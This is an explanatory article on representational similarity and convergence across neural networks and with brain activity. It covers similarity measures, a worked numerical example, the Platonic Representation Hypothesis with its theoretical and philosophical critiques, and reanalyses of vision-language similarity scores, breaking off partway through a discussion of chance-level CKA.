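# Representational convergence across neural networks and with human brain activity

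## What it means for two networks to represent the world alike

An artificial neural network is a program that learns a task from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Networks trained separately, from different random starting points and sometimes on quite different data, often come to organize their inputs in similar ways, so that inputs that lie close together in one network's internal activity tend to lie close together in another's. Researchers call this representational similarity, and they call it representational convergence when the similarity rises as networks become larger or more capable. Networks' internal activity also partly predicts brain recordings from people and animals given the same pictures or sentences. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed the boldest interpretation of these findings, which is that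 networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Whether that reading is right depends a good deal on what "similar" means. The word has several technical definitions, and they can give very different results for the same pair of networks.

### From an input to a vector

A digital picture is a grid of numbers. Each unit in the first layer of a network (a "neuron", by loose analogy) multiplies those numbers by its own set of weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The next layer does the same to the first layer's results, and so on until the last layer produces an output, such as a probability for each of a thousand object names. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the outputs are right often enough. For text, the program first splits the sentence into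 word fragments. Each layer then produces a list of numbers for every fragment, and researchers often average those lists into one.

Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers, one per neuron. This list is a vector, and it is the network's representation of the input at that layer. A layer of 768 neurons turns each picture into 768 numbers, or equivalently into a point in a 768-dimensional space. N pictures give a table with N rows and 768 columns. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) start from this table in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of similarity measures.

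Two networks can't be compared by matching their tables column by column, even if they have the same design, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. Swapping neuron 12 with neuron 300, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Two layers may also have different widths, in which case their columns don't pair up. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that one can also multiply all the vectors at a layer by any invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by the matrix's inverse. The output stays the same for every input, although each neuron's activity may look completely different.

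### Where the idea came from

Philosophers and neuroscientists faced this problem before machine-learning researchers did, since no two brains have matching neurons either. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed comparing the distances between activity patterns rather than the patterns themselves. If two networks both place "cat" near "dog" and far from "car", they represent these concepts alike in that respect, even if their individual neurons respond differently.

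Ten years later Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) built a general method on this idea in *Representational similarity analysis*. They wanted to test computational models against brain recordings but could not match a model's units to individual cells or voxels (small blocks of tissue in a brain scan). So they computed a table of dissimilarities between all pairs of stimuli, once for the brain and once for the model, and compared the tables. The same method works across species and recording techniques. *Representational maps in the brain* describes an influential early case, in which researchers used it to compare human brain scans with recordings of single cells in monkeys, both from inferior temporal cortex, a region that responds to visual objects.

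In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tested whether separately trained networks learn matching units. They trained four image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and all four reached an accuracy between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent. For each unit in one network, they looked for the unit in the same layer of another whose activity correlated with it most. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks shared a core of features while each also learned some that the other lacked. They also found that groups of units could cover the same small region of activity space even when the individual units did not match, which is a reason to compare whole patterns of activity as well as individual units.

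### The kernel and four ways to score similarity

Take N inputs and call the network's representation of input i f(xᵢ). The kernel is the N-by-N table

Kᵢⱼ = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

where the dot means: multiply the two vectors number by number and add the results. The entry is large when two inputs produce strong activity in the same direction. Neuron numbering has dropped out, and so has the width of the layer. Two networks of any size yield tables of the same size with the same row labels. They need not even take the same kind of input. Huh and colleagues give pictures to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model, so that row i of both tables concerns the same item. The researcher has to supply only the pairing.

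The **mutual nearest-neighbour score** keeps very little of this table. For each item, list the k items nearest to it in network A and the k nearest in network B, and count how many appear on both lists:

score = (1/N) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Here A(i) and B(i) are the two lists for item i. The score runs from 0 to 1 and does not depend on rotation, overall scale, the order of neighbours within a list, or how far away they are. Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models using k = 10 and 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The score rose to 0.16, or about 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Two unrelated lists of ten would share about 0.1 neighbours on average, which gives a score of 0.01. A score of 0.16 is therefore far above chance but still far from full agreement, and Huh and colleagues do not settle whether the remaining gap is noise or real difference. Part of the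 later debate is about null calibration, which rescales such scores against those from shuffled pairings.

**Centred kernel alignment**, or CKA, uses the whole table. First centre each kernel by subtracting averages until every row and column sums to zero; call the results K′ and L′. Then

CKA = Σ K′ᵢⱼL′ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K′ᵢⱼ² × Σ L′ᵢⱼ²)

with each sum running over all pairs of items. If one reads the two tables as two long arrows, this is the cosine of the angle between them, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment (2025)* explains: 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles. CKA ignores rotation and overall scale but not unequal stretching, where some directions grow and others do not. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA amounts to comparing the two systems' main directions of variation and weighting each comparison by how much variation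 the directions carry. A few large directions can therefore settle the score. In the next-to-last layer of networks that sorted pictures into ten categories, the part that two networks shared had about ten dimensions, one for each category.

Huh and colleagues tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They argue that CKA is too strict because it also measures whether two networks agree on how dissimilar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and this agreement may not matter. That is a fair reason to prefer a measure based on nearest neighbours, but they made this choice after seeing the CKA results.

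**Representational similarity analysis**, or RSA, lists the distances between all pairs of items in each system, N(N − 1)/2 of them, and correlates the two lists:

RSA = correlation(distances in A, distances in B)

Many neuroscientists measure distance as 1 minus the correlation between two activity patterns, which gives 0 for a perfect match, 1 for unrelated patterns and 2 for exact opposites (MRC CBU). Researchers can then compare the two sets of distances using an ordinary (Pearson) correlation or one based only on rank order. Like CKA, RSA ignores rotation and overall scale, and *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams et al., 2021) describes both methods as comparisons of essentially the same table. With rank order, RSA also ignores the exact distances and keeps only their order.

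**Linear prediction** drops the tables and asks whether one system's activity can be calculated from the other's. A regression expresses each neuron of A as a weighted sum of the neurons of B, and the score is the share of variation that the fit explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

Because the regression fits the weights, rotating, rescaling or unequally stretching B does not change how well it predicts A. The measure is not symmetric, since B may predict A well even when A predicts B badly. A theorem by Kornblith and colleagues implies that once B has at least as many independent neurons as there are inputs, the fit is perfect whatever the neurons represent. Researchers who compare models with brains therefore fit the weights on some inputs and score the predictions on others, as in Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks vision models by their match to brain recordings.

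The choice of measure can matter a great deal. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks of identical design from different random starts and tested how often each measure matched a layer in one network to the corresponding layer in another. CKA was right 99.3 per cent of the time and linear regression 45.4 per cent. Older methods based on canonical correlation, most of which weight small directions of variation nearly as heavily as large ones, were right at most 15.1 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that CKA captures something real about trained networks. The test provides little evidence about whether CKA suits a comparison of language with vision, where there is no correct layer to find.

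### A worked example

Suppose two tiny networks represent five things with two numbers each.

| Item | Network A | Network B | Network B, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| dog | (5, 0) | (0, 18) | (0, 18) |
| cat | (9, 0) | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |
| trout | (35, 0) | (0, 70) | (0, 70) |
| wagon | (0, 12) | (24, 0) | (240, 0) |

Apart from the horse, no item has the same coordinates in A and B. Yet B is just A with the axes swapped, all lengths doubled, and dog and cat in each other's places. Taking straight-line distances and k = 2, the neighbour lists are these:

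| Item | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse | dog (5), cat (9) | cat (10), dog (18) | 2 |
| dog | cat (4), horse (5) | cat (8), horse (18) | 2 |
| cat | dog (4), horse (9) | dog (8), horse (10) | 2 |
| trout | cat (26), dog (30) | dog (52), cat (60) | 2 |
| wagon | horse (12), dog (13) | horse (24), cat (26) | 1 |

Nine of the ten places agree, so the mutual nearest-neighbour score is 0.9. The chance level is high with so few items, because two random pairs drawn from four candidates share one item on average, which gives 0.5. RSA compares the ten pairwise distances in each network, listed here in the order horse–dog, horse–cat, horse–trout, horse–wagon, dog–cat and so on. The distances are 5, 9, 35, 12, 4, 30, 13, 26, 15, 37 in network A and 18, 10, 70, 24, 8, 52, 30, 60, 26, 74 in network B. The correlation between the two lists is 0.97.

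If the wagon in network B moves ten times as far out, from 24 to 240, its nearest neighbours are still the horse and the cat. The wagon isn't among the nearest neighbours of any other item, before or after the move, so the neighbour score stays the same. But four of B's ten distances rise to between 240 and 250, while the corresponding distances in A are 12, 13, 15 and 37.

| Score between A and B | Before the stretch | After |
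|---|---|---|
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 2) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| RSA (Pearson) | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| RSA (rank order) | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| CKA | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Linear prediction of A from B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Linear prediction survives because only the wagon uses B's first coordinate. Moving the wagon stretches that one axis tenfold, and the regression undoes the stretch by dividing a weight by ten. Both verdicts are correct, because the two networks still put the same things next to each other but now differ a great deal in how odd a wagon is among animals. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) base their analysis on this distinction between which items are related to one another and the numerical distances between them. They argue that earlier studies, by comparing neighbour scores with CKA and RSA, had confused it with the difference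 between local and global structure.

### What the scores leave out

None of these numbers measures how a network uses its representation. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two networks can have seemingly similar representations but different outputs, or the same outputs but dissimilar representations.

RSA and CKA also don't measure how a network divides work among its neurons. To test this, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and added a term to the training objective that pushed individual neurons to specialise in a single digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5 per cent. RSA between the specialised and ordinary networks was 0.961, compared with 0.958 among ordinary networks, and CKA was 0.976 in both cases. A measure that compares how the neurons group by what they respond to fell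 from 0.96 to 0.50. The definitions partly guarantee this sort of result, since a score that ignores rotation cannot detect which neuron carries what information. The specialised networks also did somewhat worse on heavily blurred digits, getting 28 per cent right against 32 per cent for the ordinary ones. Although the gap is small and the task is a toy one, this finding is more telling because it shows a difference in behaviour between networks that RSA and CKA rate as equivalent.

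### Four claims that people run together

A claim that two systems are similar describes one pair at one moment. A single similarity score can support the claim, provided that someone has worked out what score to expect by chance.

The claim that similarity rises with capability describes a trend, so testing it requires scores from many models of different strength. All networks might be moderately similar with no such trend, or the scores might rise steadily while remaining low, which is roughly how Huh and colleagues describe their results for language and vision.

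The claim that networks share a model of reality is stronger still. Huh and colleagues borrow the label "Anna Karenina scenario" for the possibility that all well-performing networks represent the world in the same way, and reserve "platonic" for the case where the common representation also reflects the statistics of the world behind the data. Networks might agree for other reasons, just as two maps copied from the same faulty survey would match. Among the limits of their argument, Huh and colleagues note that researchers often aim for systems that resemble human reasoning, and that the available hardware favours some designs over others. Supporting the platonic claim requires a comparison with something outside the networks, or a theory of why learning should lead to a representation that reflects the world.

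The claim that two systems "want the same things" is about their goals, the outcomes their behaviour is organised to bring about across varied situations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If he is right, two systems could share a highly accurate picture of the world, including what humans want, and still work towards opposite ends, just as two chess masters can agree completely about a position while each tries to beat the other. The thesis covers which combinations are possible but not which ones training tends to produce, so a link between shared representations and shared goals would need separate evidence.

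## Theoretical reasons to expect convergence

The platonic representation hypothesis, as Huh and colleagues state it, is that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces, even when they have different training objectives and learn from different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues suppose that reality consists of events that happen with certain probabilities, and that a photograph and a sentence can be two measurements of the same event. A statistical model of reality therefore describes how likely the events are, alone and together, rather than how likely particular pixels or words are. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. The shadows correspond to the training data and the objects to the events.

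### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why training might lead to such a model. One is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A network that only has to tell cats from cars can use almost any cue, such as fur or wheels. If it also has to judge distances, name breeds and read road signs, most of those cues are no longer enough. Huh and colleagues call this the multitask scaling hypothesis, and they treat every training example and every objective as a further constraint. Cao and Yamins had already argued for this idea as the "contravariance principle", which holds that harder goals have fewer solutions.

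Adding tasks can't enlarge the set of solutions, since whatever solves ten tasks also solves any five of them. But the set can shrink without its members becoming more alike. A task also constrains only a network's output, and the invertible matrices that Kornblith and colleagues describe can change a layer's kernel without changing that output. So the argument for convergence also needs the assumption that the solutions training reaches grow more alike as tasks are added. Finding that networks of equal size become no more similar when trained on more tasks would count against this assumption.

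The capacity hypothesis holds that large networks are more likely than small ones to converge on similar representations. If there is a best representation for the usual training objectives, small networks may be unable to express it, and two with different designs will probably approximate it differently, whereas two large networks can both come close. This assumes that there is one best representation rather than many equally good ones, that there is enough data and good enough optimisation to find it, and that the objectives have nearly the same optimum. It would be evidence against the hypothesis if large networks of different designs reached the same low error but stayed as dissimilar as small ones.

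Huh and colleagues' simplicity bias hypothesis is that deep networks tend towards simple fits to the data, and that bigger networks do so more strongly. This bias could keep larger networks from diverging, which they might otherwise do because they can fit the same data in more ways, including needlessly complicated ones. Some of the bias is added deliberately through techniques such as weight decay, a common method that shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step, and some seems to arise without anyone adding it. The argument assumes that simple fits produce roughly the same representation in networks of different design. One could test this by strengthening or weakening the bias at a fixed network size and checking whether representational similarity changes too.

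Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn the first of these ideas into theorems. Two layers agree weakly if a linear map plus a shift turns one layer's activity into the other's, and strongly if their individual neurons match one to one, apart from rescaling. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two networks agree weakly at two successive layers, and every neuron in the earlier layer affects performance on the task, then the networks must also agree strongly at the earlier layer. For neurons that turn negative sums into zero, the proof relies on the sharp bend in their response at zero. A linear map can rotate and stretch activity but can't remove the bend, so the bends in the two networks have to fall in the same places.

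If the task does not need every neuron, the guarantee becomes

share of matched neurons ≥ m/d

where d is the width of the layer and m is the smallest number of active bends with which any network of that general design could solve the task. A task that needs 200 of them in a layer of 1,000 neurons guarantees a match for only 20 per cent. A further set of theorems shows that, for minimal networks on hard tasks, weak agreement at the last layer spreads back through all the earlier ones. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is "probably inevitable".

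That seems too strong for ordinary networks, which usually have far more neurons than their task needs. It is also doubtful between language and vision models. Two networks that solve the same task perfectly produce the same outputs almost by definition, but a language model and a vision model have different outputs, so the theorem's starting assumption doesn't hold.

### From co-occurrence to a common kernel

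Huh and colleagues also derive one candidate for the representation on which networks might converge. They imagine a world of separate events. Each event has exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either. Mathematicians call this kind of one-to-one correspondence a bijection.

A contrastive learner is a network trained to tell real pairs of observations, which occurred close together in time, from random pairs, which were drawn independently. The network maps each observation x to a vector f(x) and uses the inner product f(a) · f(b) to estimate the log odds that the pair (a, b) is real.

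Suppose that a is snow and b is a husky. Each makes up a tenth of all observations, so P(a) = P(b) = 0.1, and the two together make up 4 per cent of real pairs, so P(a,b) = 0.04. Among random pairs the combination turns up with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the network sees 10,000 real pairs and 10,000 random ones, about 400 of the real pairs and 100 of the random pairs will be snow followed by a husky. When this combination appears, then, the best possible estimate is that it is real with probability 400/500 = 0.8. Those are odds of 4 to 1, and the log odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. The same reasoning gives, for any pair,

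f(a) · f(b) = ln [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It is positive when a and b occur together more often than chance, zero when they are independent and negative when they occur together less often. The constant depends only on the mix of real and random pairs, and is zero when there are equally many of each. A widely used variant, in which the network picks the one real partner from among many random ones, gives the same formula except for the offset and a scale factor.

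The last step uses the bijection. If every event has its own picture and its own caption, then replacing events by pictures, or by captions, only changes their names. The snow picture occurs with the husky picture exactly as often as the snow caption occurs with the husky caption. Both probabilities are 0.04, and both networks must arrive at ln 4:

f_image(a) · f_image(b) − c = PMI(a,b) = f_text(a) · f_text(b) − c′

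The two kernels therefore differ only by a constant, which affects neither distances nor CKA. A vision network and a language network would have the same geometry even if neither had been trained on the other's data.

This requires unlimited data, perfect training and a PMI table that inner products can reproduce. The squared distance between f(a) and f(b) can't be negative, so the table must satisfy P(a,a) × P(b,b) ≥ P(a,b)². If snow follows snow as often as a husky follows a husky, each of these pairings must therefore make up at least 4 per cent of real pairs. The existence proof in Huh and colleagues has a stricter condition, that no two different events co-occur more often than chance, which rules out the snow and husky example. Huh and colleagues call their condition somewhat strict but expect that it can be relaxed, since convergence does not need an exact representation.

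The derivation also covers only contrastive learners, while most language models learn by predicting the next piece of text. Huh and colleagues only cite related results for predictive training. PMI describes only how often things occur in pairs, so a network could represent every pair correctly and still represent little about what causes what.

The conclusion is much stronger than Huh and colleagues' evidence for convergence. Identical kernels would give a CKA of exactly 1, whereas their evidence comes mainly from shared nearest neighbours. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange similarity criteria in a lattice, a partial ordering by strictness, with the claimed convergence at the top and the neighbour scores near the bottom. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, defend a weaker "Aristotelian" version, in which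 networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. Shi and colleagues think it is too early to settle for this version and that convergence of the whole geometry remains an open question.

### When one caption covers two events

The derivation depends heavily on the bijection, which is its least realistic assumption. The example could also include a dachshund, which makes up another tenth of observations but occurs with snow only as often as chance predicts. The two breeds look different in photographs, but both have the caption "a dog", so the captions no longer correspond one-to-one with what was observed.

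| Pair | Share of real pairs | Share expected by chance | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: snow, husky | 0.04 | 0.01 | 4 | 1.39 |
| Photographs: snow, dachshund | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| Captions: "snow", "a dog" | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.92 |

The language network has a single vector for "a dog", so its kernel contains 0.92 for both breeds, where the vision network's kernel has 1.39 for one and 0 for the other. Adding a constant doesn't help, because it shifts every entry equally and leaves the two entries the same. A larger language network trained on more captions of the same kind would get closer to 0.92 without getting closer to the vision network's values.

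Huh and colleagues acknowledge that images and text may not convey all the same information. They ask whether words can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could express "I believe in the freedom of speech". For such cases they suggest a weaker hypothesis, that representations become similar up to a ceiling set by the information the two kinds of data share and by the capacity of each network. Consistent with this, longer captions gave higher similarity scores in their preliminary test. But they have not proved that the ceiling exists, and they leave open whether it matters in practice. If it is low, scaling up a language model and a vision model will not make their representations very similar.

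### Colour as an illustration

Huh and colleagues illustrate the co-occurrence argument with colour. For images, they counted co-occurrences directly from pixels, without training a network. They sampled from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, taking 300,000 pairs of pixels at most four pixels apart and rounding the colours to a grid. They then counted how often each pair of colours appeared near each other and computed the pair's PMI, treating a low value as a large distance.

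On the language side, they put each of twenty colour words into three short sentences, such as "The color red". They used two language models, one trained contrastively and one trained to fill in missing words, and measured the distances between each model's average vectors for the words. Finally, they arranged each set of colours in three dimensions to match the measured distances as closely as possible, and rotated, flipped and rescaled the results to line up with CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look like equal differences to people.

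The layouts from pixels and from words both roughly resemble the human one. The language part builds on a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, who also found a closer match in larger language models.

The result shows that word use and pixel counts carry overlapping information about colour, as the argument predicts. It is weak support for the wider hypothesis because the study covers only twenty words, and words and pixels correspond unusually well for colour, which makes the one-to-one assumption easier to satisfy. Because the picture side is a table of counts, the study also does not show that a trained vision network would arrive at the same layout.

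### Proofs for simpler systems

Other theorems establish some form of convergence without assuming a world of discrete events. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves such a result for a large family of models that learn to predict one thing from another. The weights of such a network cannot be recovered from its behaviour, because many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Under certain conditions, however, its representation is identifiable up to a linear map, meaning that if two models in the family assign the same probabilities to everything, some matrix turns one representation into the other.

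This constraint holds for architectures used in practice, but a linear map can stretch some directions far more than others. In the example of the horse and the wagon, linear prediction still worked after such a stretch, but CKA fell. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect linear translation between such models, but not similar kernels. It also assumes that the two models make the same predictions, which a language model and a vision model do not.

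In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) prove that kernels match for a much simpler kind of network, the deep linear network, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. They place such a network between two frozen matrices, which represent the rest of a larger system. They then consider two of these networks, with different depths and widths, that learn the same targets from the same inputs transformed by different invertible matrices. These transformations represent differences like the one between a picture and its caption.

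Here too, multiplying one layer's weights by an invertible matrix and the next layer's by its inverse changes the representation between them but not the output. So almost all solutions with the lowest possible error have representations that do not match, and accuracy does not determine which solution a network reaches.

The training method breaks the tie. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. Because its steps have a finite size, it approximately minimises

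error + η × average squared size of the gradient

where η is the step size and the gradient measures how strongly each example pushes on the weights. Among the equally accurate solutions, the second term has a single minimum, apart from rotations. At that minimum the representation no longer depends on the scrambling or on the frozen matrices. Every layer of one network then matches every layer of the other, up to rotation and scale.

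Ziyin and Chuang point out that none of the three proposed causes applies here. There is only one task, and all the competing solutions compute the same function, so they are equally simple in that sense. One could still call the gradient term a different kind of simplicity bias, but not the kind engineers usually add. Weight decay, which Huh and colleagues mention as a source of simplicity bias, destroys the match in this model.

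Ziyin and Chuang list five other conditions that break the match between networks. If the training steps are infinitely small, the starting weights permanently affect the result. Training may also stop short of the best solution, or the common solution may lie in a valley so sharp that SGD cannot settle there. The match also fails when each network's data contain something the other's lack, or when the two networks learn differently transformed targets. These last two conditions are normal when one network learns from pictures and the other from text.

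The theorem also predicts that all the trainable layers within one network will match one another. Layers in real networks differ enough that Kornblith and colleagues could use CKA to tell corresponding layers from the rest. Ziyin and Chuang cite a CKA of around 0.2 for real models, whereas their theorem predicts 1. The proof does show that training can produce matching representations even when the task does not require them.

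*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies the world models that networks might contain, without considering how the networks are trained. A transducer is a machine with hidden states. When it receives an action, it produces an output and moves to a new state, with certain probabilities. One simple transducer has two states and outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on while it receives "continue", and pauses when it receives "stay". Another behaves the same way but has four states, two of them redundant, and merging states turns it into the smaller machine. If all machines with the same behaviour reduced to one smallest machine in this way, networks that learned the behaviour would at least have a common structure on which they could converge.

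This is false for ordinary transducers. Earlier work had shown that they need not have a unique smallest version, and Cifuentes proves that the claim still fails when approximate matches are allowed. The claim is true for linear transducers, whose states are vectors and may involve negative "probabilities", and for predictive transducers, in which the last state, action and output determine the next state. Two real networks never learn exactly the same thing, so it matters whether the common form survives small differences in behaviour. Cifuentes adds that it does in these two families, under some conditions. For linear transducers, the error in mapping to the common form grows in proportion to the difference in behaviour when that difference is small.

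The result supports convergence only if networks contain such machines. Cifuentes cites experiments that partly find predictive machines in networks' internal activity, but knows of none that has found linear machines. The result also doesn't establish whether training would lead a network to the smallest machine rather than a needlessly large one.

### Contact with reality, or shared human practice?

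Phillip Isola, who helped propose the hypothesis, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that half of the research community calls it obvious and the other half calls it "obviously wrong". They may disagree partly because they have different claims in mind. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) distinguish five claims: that independently trained representations share structure, that the shared structure is growing, that it represents the world accurately, that its accuracy is increasing, and that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. They accept the first claim, take no position on the next three and reject the last.

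In Ramidi and Scharp's simplest argument, the word for "dragon" is represented near the words for "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons have similar neighbours, although there are no dragons for these representations to reflect. Other words partly describe the observer. Room-temperature water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold water, so "warm" and "cold" do not simply name properties of the water. Ramidi and Scharp add that on many philosophical accounts "good" and "ought" refer to nothing fundamental, or to nothing at all.

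They also use Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before some date, or blue and not observed before it. All the emeralds anyone has seen so far are both green and grue. "Grue" looks contrived to English speakers, but in a language that had "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as basic words, "green" would need the contrived definition. So finding the category "green" in several languages is poor evidence that green is a basic feature of the world.

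These arguments are persuasive against the word "fundamental", but Huh and colleagues may not need it. In their formal account, an event can be any variable that indexes observations and needs no further physical meaning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) therefore distinguishes two readings of their hypothesis. On the modest reading, networks converge on a statistical model of whatever produces their data. On the strong reading, they recover the structure of reality itself. The mathematics supports only the modest reading, but Landau and Keren think that Huh and colleagues invite the strong one by comparing their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal how the world is.

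Dragons are a problem even for the modest reading, because a drawing of a dragon is not an observation of a dragon. One can reply that drawing dragons and telling stories about them are also events, but then the "reality" that networks model includes people's habits of drawing and storytelling. This is close to the explanation that Ramidi and Scharp prefer, in which things occur together in human experience and networks learn these patterns from what people write and the pictures they take. For example, hikers encounter mountains and trails together, so they mention and photograph them together.

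People also shape the data in less obvious ways. Ordinary photographs record only the light that human eyes can see, usually from about eye level, and sound recordings suit human hearing. This matters for the colour study, where photographs made for human eyes reproduced the layout of human colour perception. Huh and colleagues list a preference for human-like reasoning among their caveats. This preference could similarly shape the networks themselves, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

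*Reality and Practice*, a paper based on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, goes further in this direction. It argues that the Platonic interpretation is optional because the formal apparatus compares only relations between items and its end point is a co-occurrence statistic. On this reading, categories are useful groupings whose members share overlapping resemblances rather than a common essence, and pictures and words go together because people use them together in a physical world that limits what works. The common geometry would then reflect people's practices at a particular time, so it should drift as those practices change, and drift less for snow than for fashion.

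Both sides trace the shared structure to co-occurrence, but they disagree about how much it matters that the data about the world comes through people. Landau and Keren raise a separate problem, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that would remain even if no people were involved. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in bad light. The state might represent dogs, with occasional errors, or it might correctly represent "dog or badly lit horse". Two networks that both respond this way will have similar kernels under either interpretation, so no similarity score can show which interpretation is right.

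Landau and Keren look for an answer in the function of internal states. On Nicholas Shea's theory, an internal state gets its content from its role in behaviour that learning or design has made reliably successful. Applying this theory would require researchers to trace how later parts of a network use a representation, as well as compare it with another network's.

Huh and colleagues also limit their claim to systems that have to do well on many tasks. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common. For a narrow purpose, a shortcut or a representation detached from reality may be more efficient. They add that robotics has so far shown less convergence than vision and language, partly because slow and expensive hardware limits the data. The restriction is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because if two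 capable networks turn out to be dissimilar, a defender can always say their tasks were too narrow.

Better tests would compare networks with a structure that researchers know independently. Ramidi and Scharp suggest simulated worlds in which the experimenter sets the underlying facts, generates pictures, sounds and text from them, and checks whether separately trained networks recover those facts. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues) uses astronomy, where researchers can compare networks' representations of galaxies with the physical parameters that astronomers already use. People build the telescopes and choose the parameters, but human habits do not determine which properties of a galaxy occur together.

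## Similarity scores between vision and language models, before and after statistical correction

Huh and colleagues supported the platonic representation hypothesis with two experiments of their own. They compared vision models with each other in one and with language models in the other. In both, more capable models had more similar representations. Two groups reanalysed the comparison between vision and language in 2026 and came to different conclusions about what the networks share.

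### Vision models compared with each other

Huh and colleagues collected 78 vision models. Seventeen were vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them together, and the other 61 were ResNets, an older design. One ResNet was untrained, with random weights. The other 60 were trained contrastively, many of them on artificial images rather than photographs.

Huh and colleagues measured capability with 19 classification tasks from the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark. They trained a linear classifier on each network's representations without changing the network itself, so a good result means the representations already separated the categories well. They then grouped the models by their results and computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score between models in the same group, using k = 10 and 1,000 scene photographs from Places-365. The models in the strongest group were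 the most similar to each other, while the weak models varied much more.

This fits the hypothesis, but the groups may have differed in more than capability. A network trained only on artificial images will probably do badly on the tasks and also have an unusual representation, so part of the trend may come from the training data. Comparing strong and weak models trained on the same photographs would separate the effect of capability from that of training data.

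### Pictures compared with captions

In their second experiment, Huh and colleagues used five families of vision transformers on the 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures. One was trained to name objects, another to fill in hidden patches, and a third, DINOv2, to represent pictures without any labels. The fourth, CLIP, was trained to match pictures with captions, and the fifth was a version of CLIP with further training on object names. The language models came from BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, three openly available families from 2022 and 2023.

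Because nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model should match which layer of a vision model, Huh and colleagues computed the neighbour score for every pair of layers and kept the highest. The result also depended on how they reduced a caption to a single vector. Averaging the vectors of all the word fragments showed similarity, but using only the last fragment's vector gave no strong sign of it.

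They measured language skill by how well each model predicted 4 million fragments of web text. The similarity score rose roughly linearly with this skill, and better vision models also tended to have higher scores. CLIP scored higher than the other vision models, as expected from its training on captions. Its score fell after further training on object names.

Language models that were more similar to DINOv2 did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. Huh and colleagues see this as evidence for their hypothesis, since a more accurate representation of reality should help with many tasks. But larger language models do better on most tests, so similarity and test results could both rise with size even if neither depends on the other.

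Huh and colleagues leave open whether their top score of about 0.16 is high, and we can't tell from the score alone. Suppose two models sort the 1,024 items into the same sixteen topics of 64 items each, but their choices of neighbours within a topic are unrelated. Each item's ten neighbours then come from the 63 other items in its topic, and each neighbour in one model has a 10 in 63 chance of being a neighbour in the other. The expected score is 10/63, or about 0.16. Two models could therefore reach the top score by agreeing only on broad topics, or by agreeing closely about some items and not at all about others.

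### How unrelated networks can look similar

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić show that large networks can get higher similarity scores merely because they are wide and deep.

The effect of width is easiest to see with pure noise. Suppose two networks each assign a random vector to every one of 1,024 items. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so the inner product of two different items' vectors is tiny compared with that of a vector with itself. Both kernels then have large values on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else. CKA is therefore high, even though the kernels have nothing in common except that each item is similar to itself.

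For n items and two layers of width d filled with random numbers, the chance level works out at roughly

expected CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

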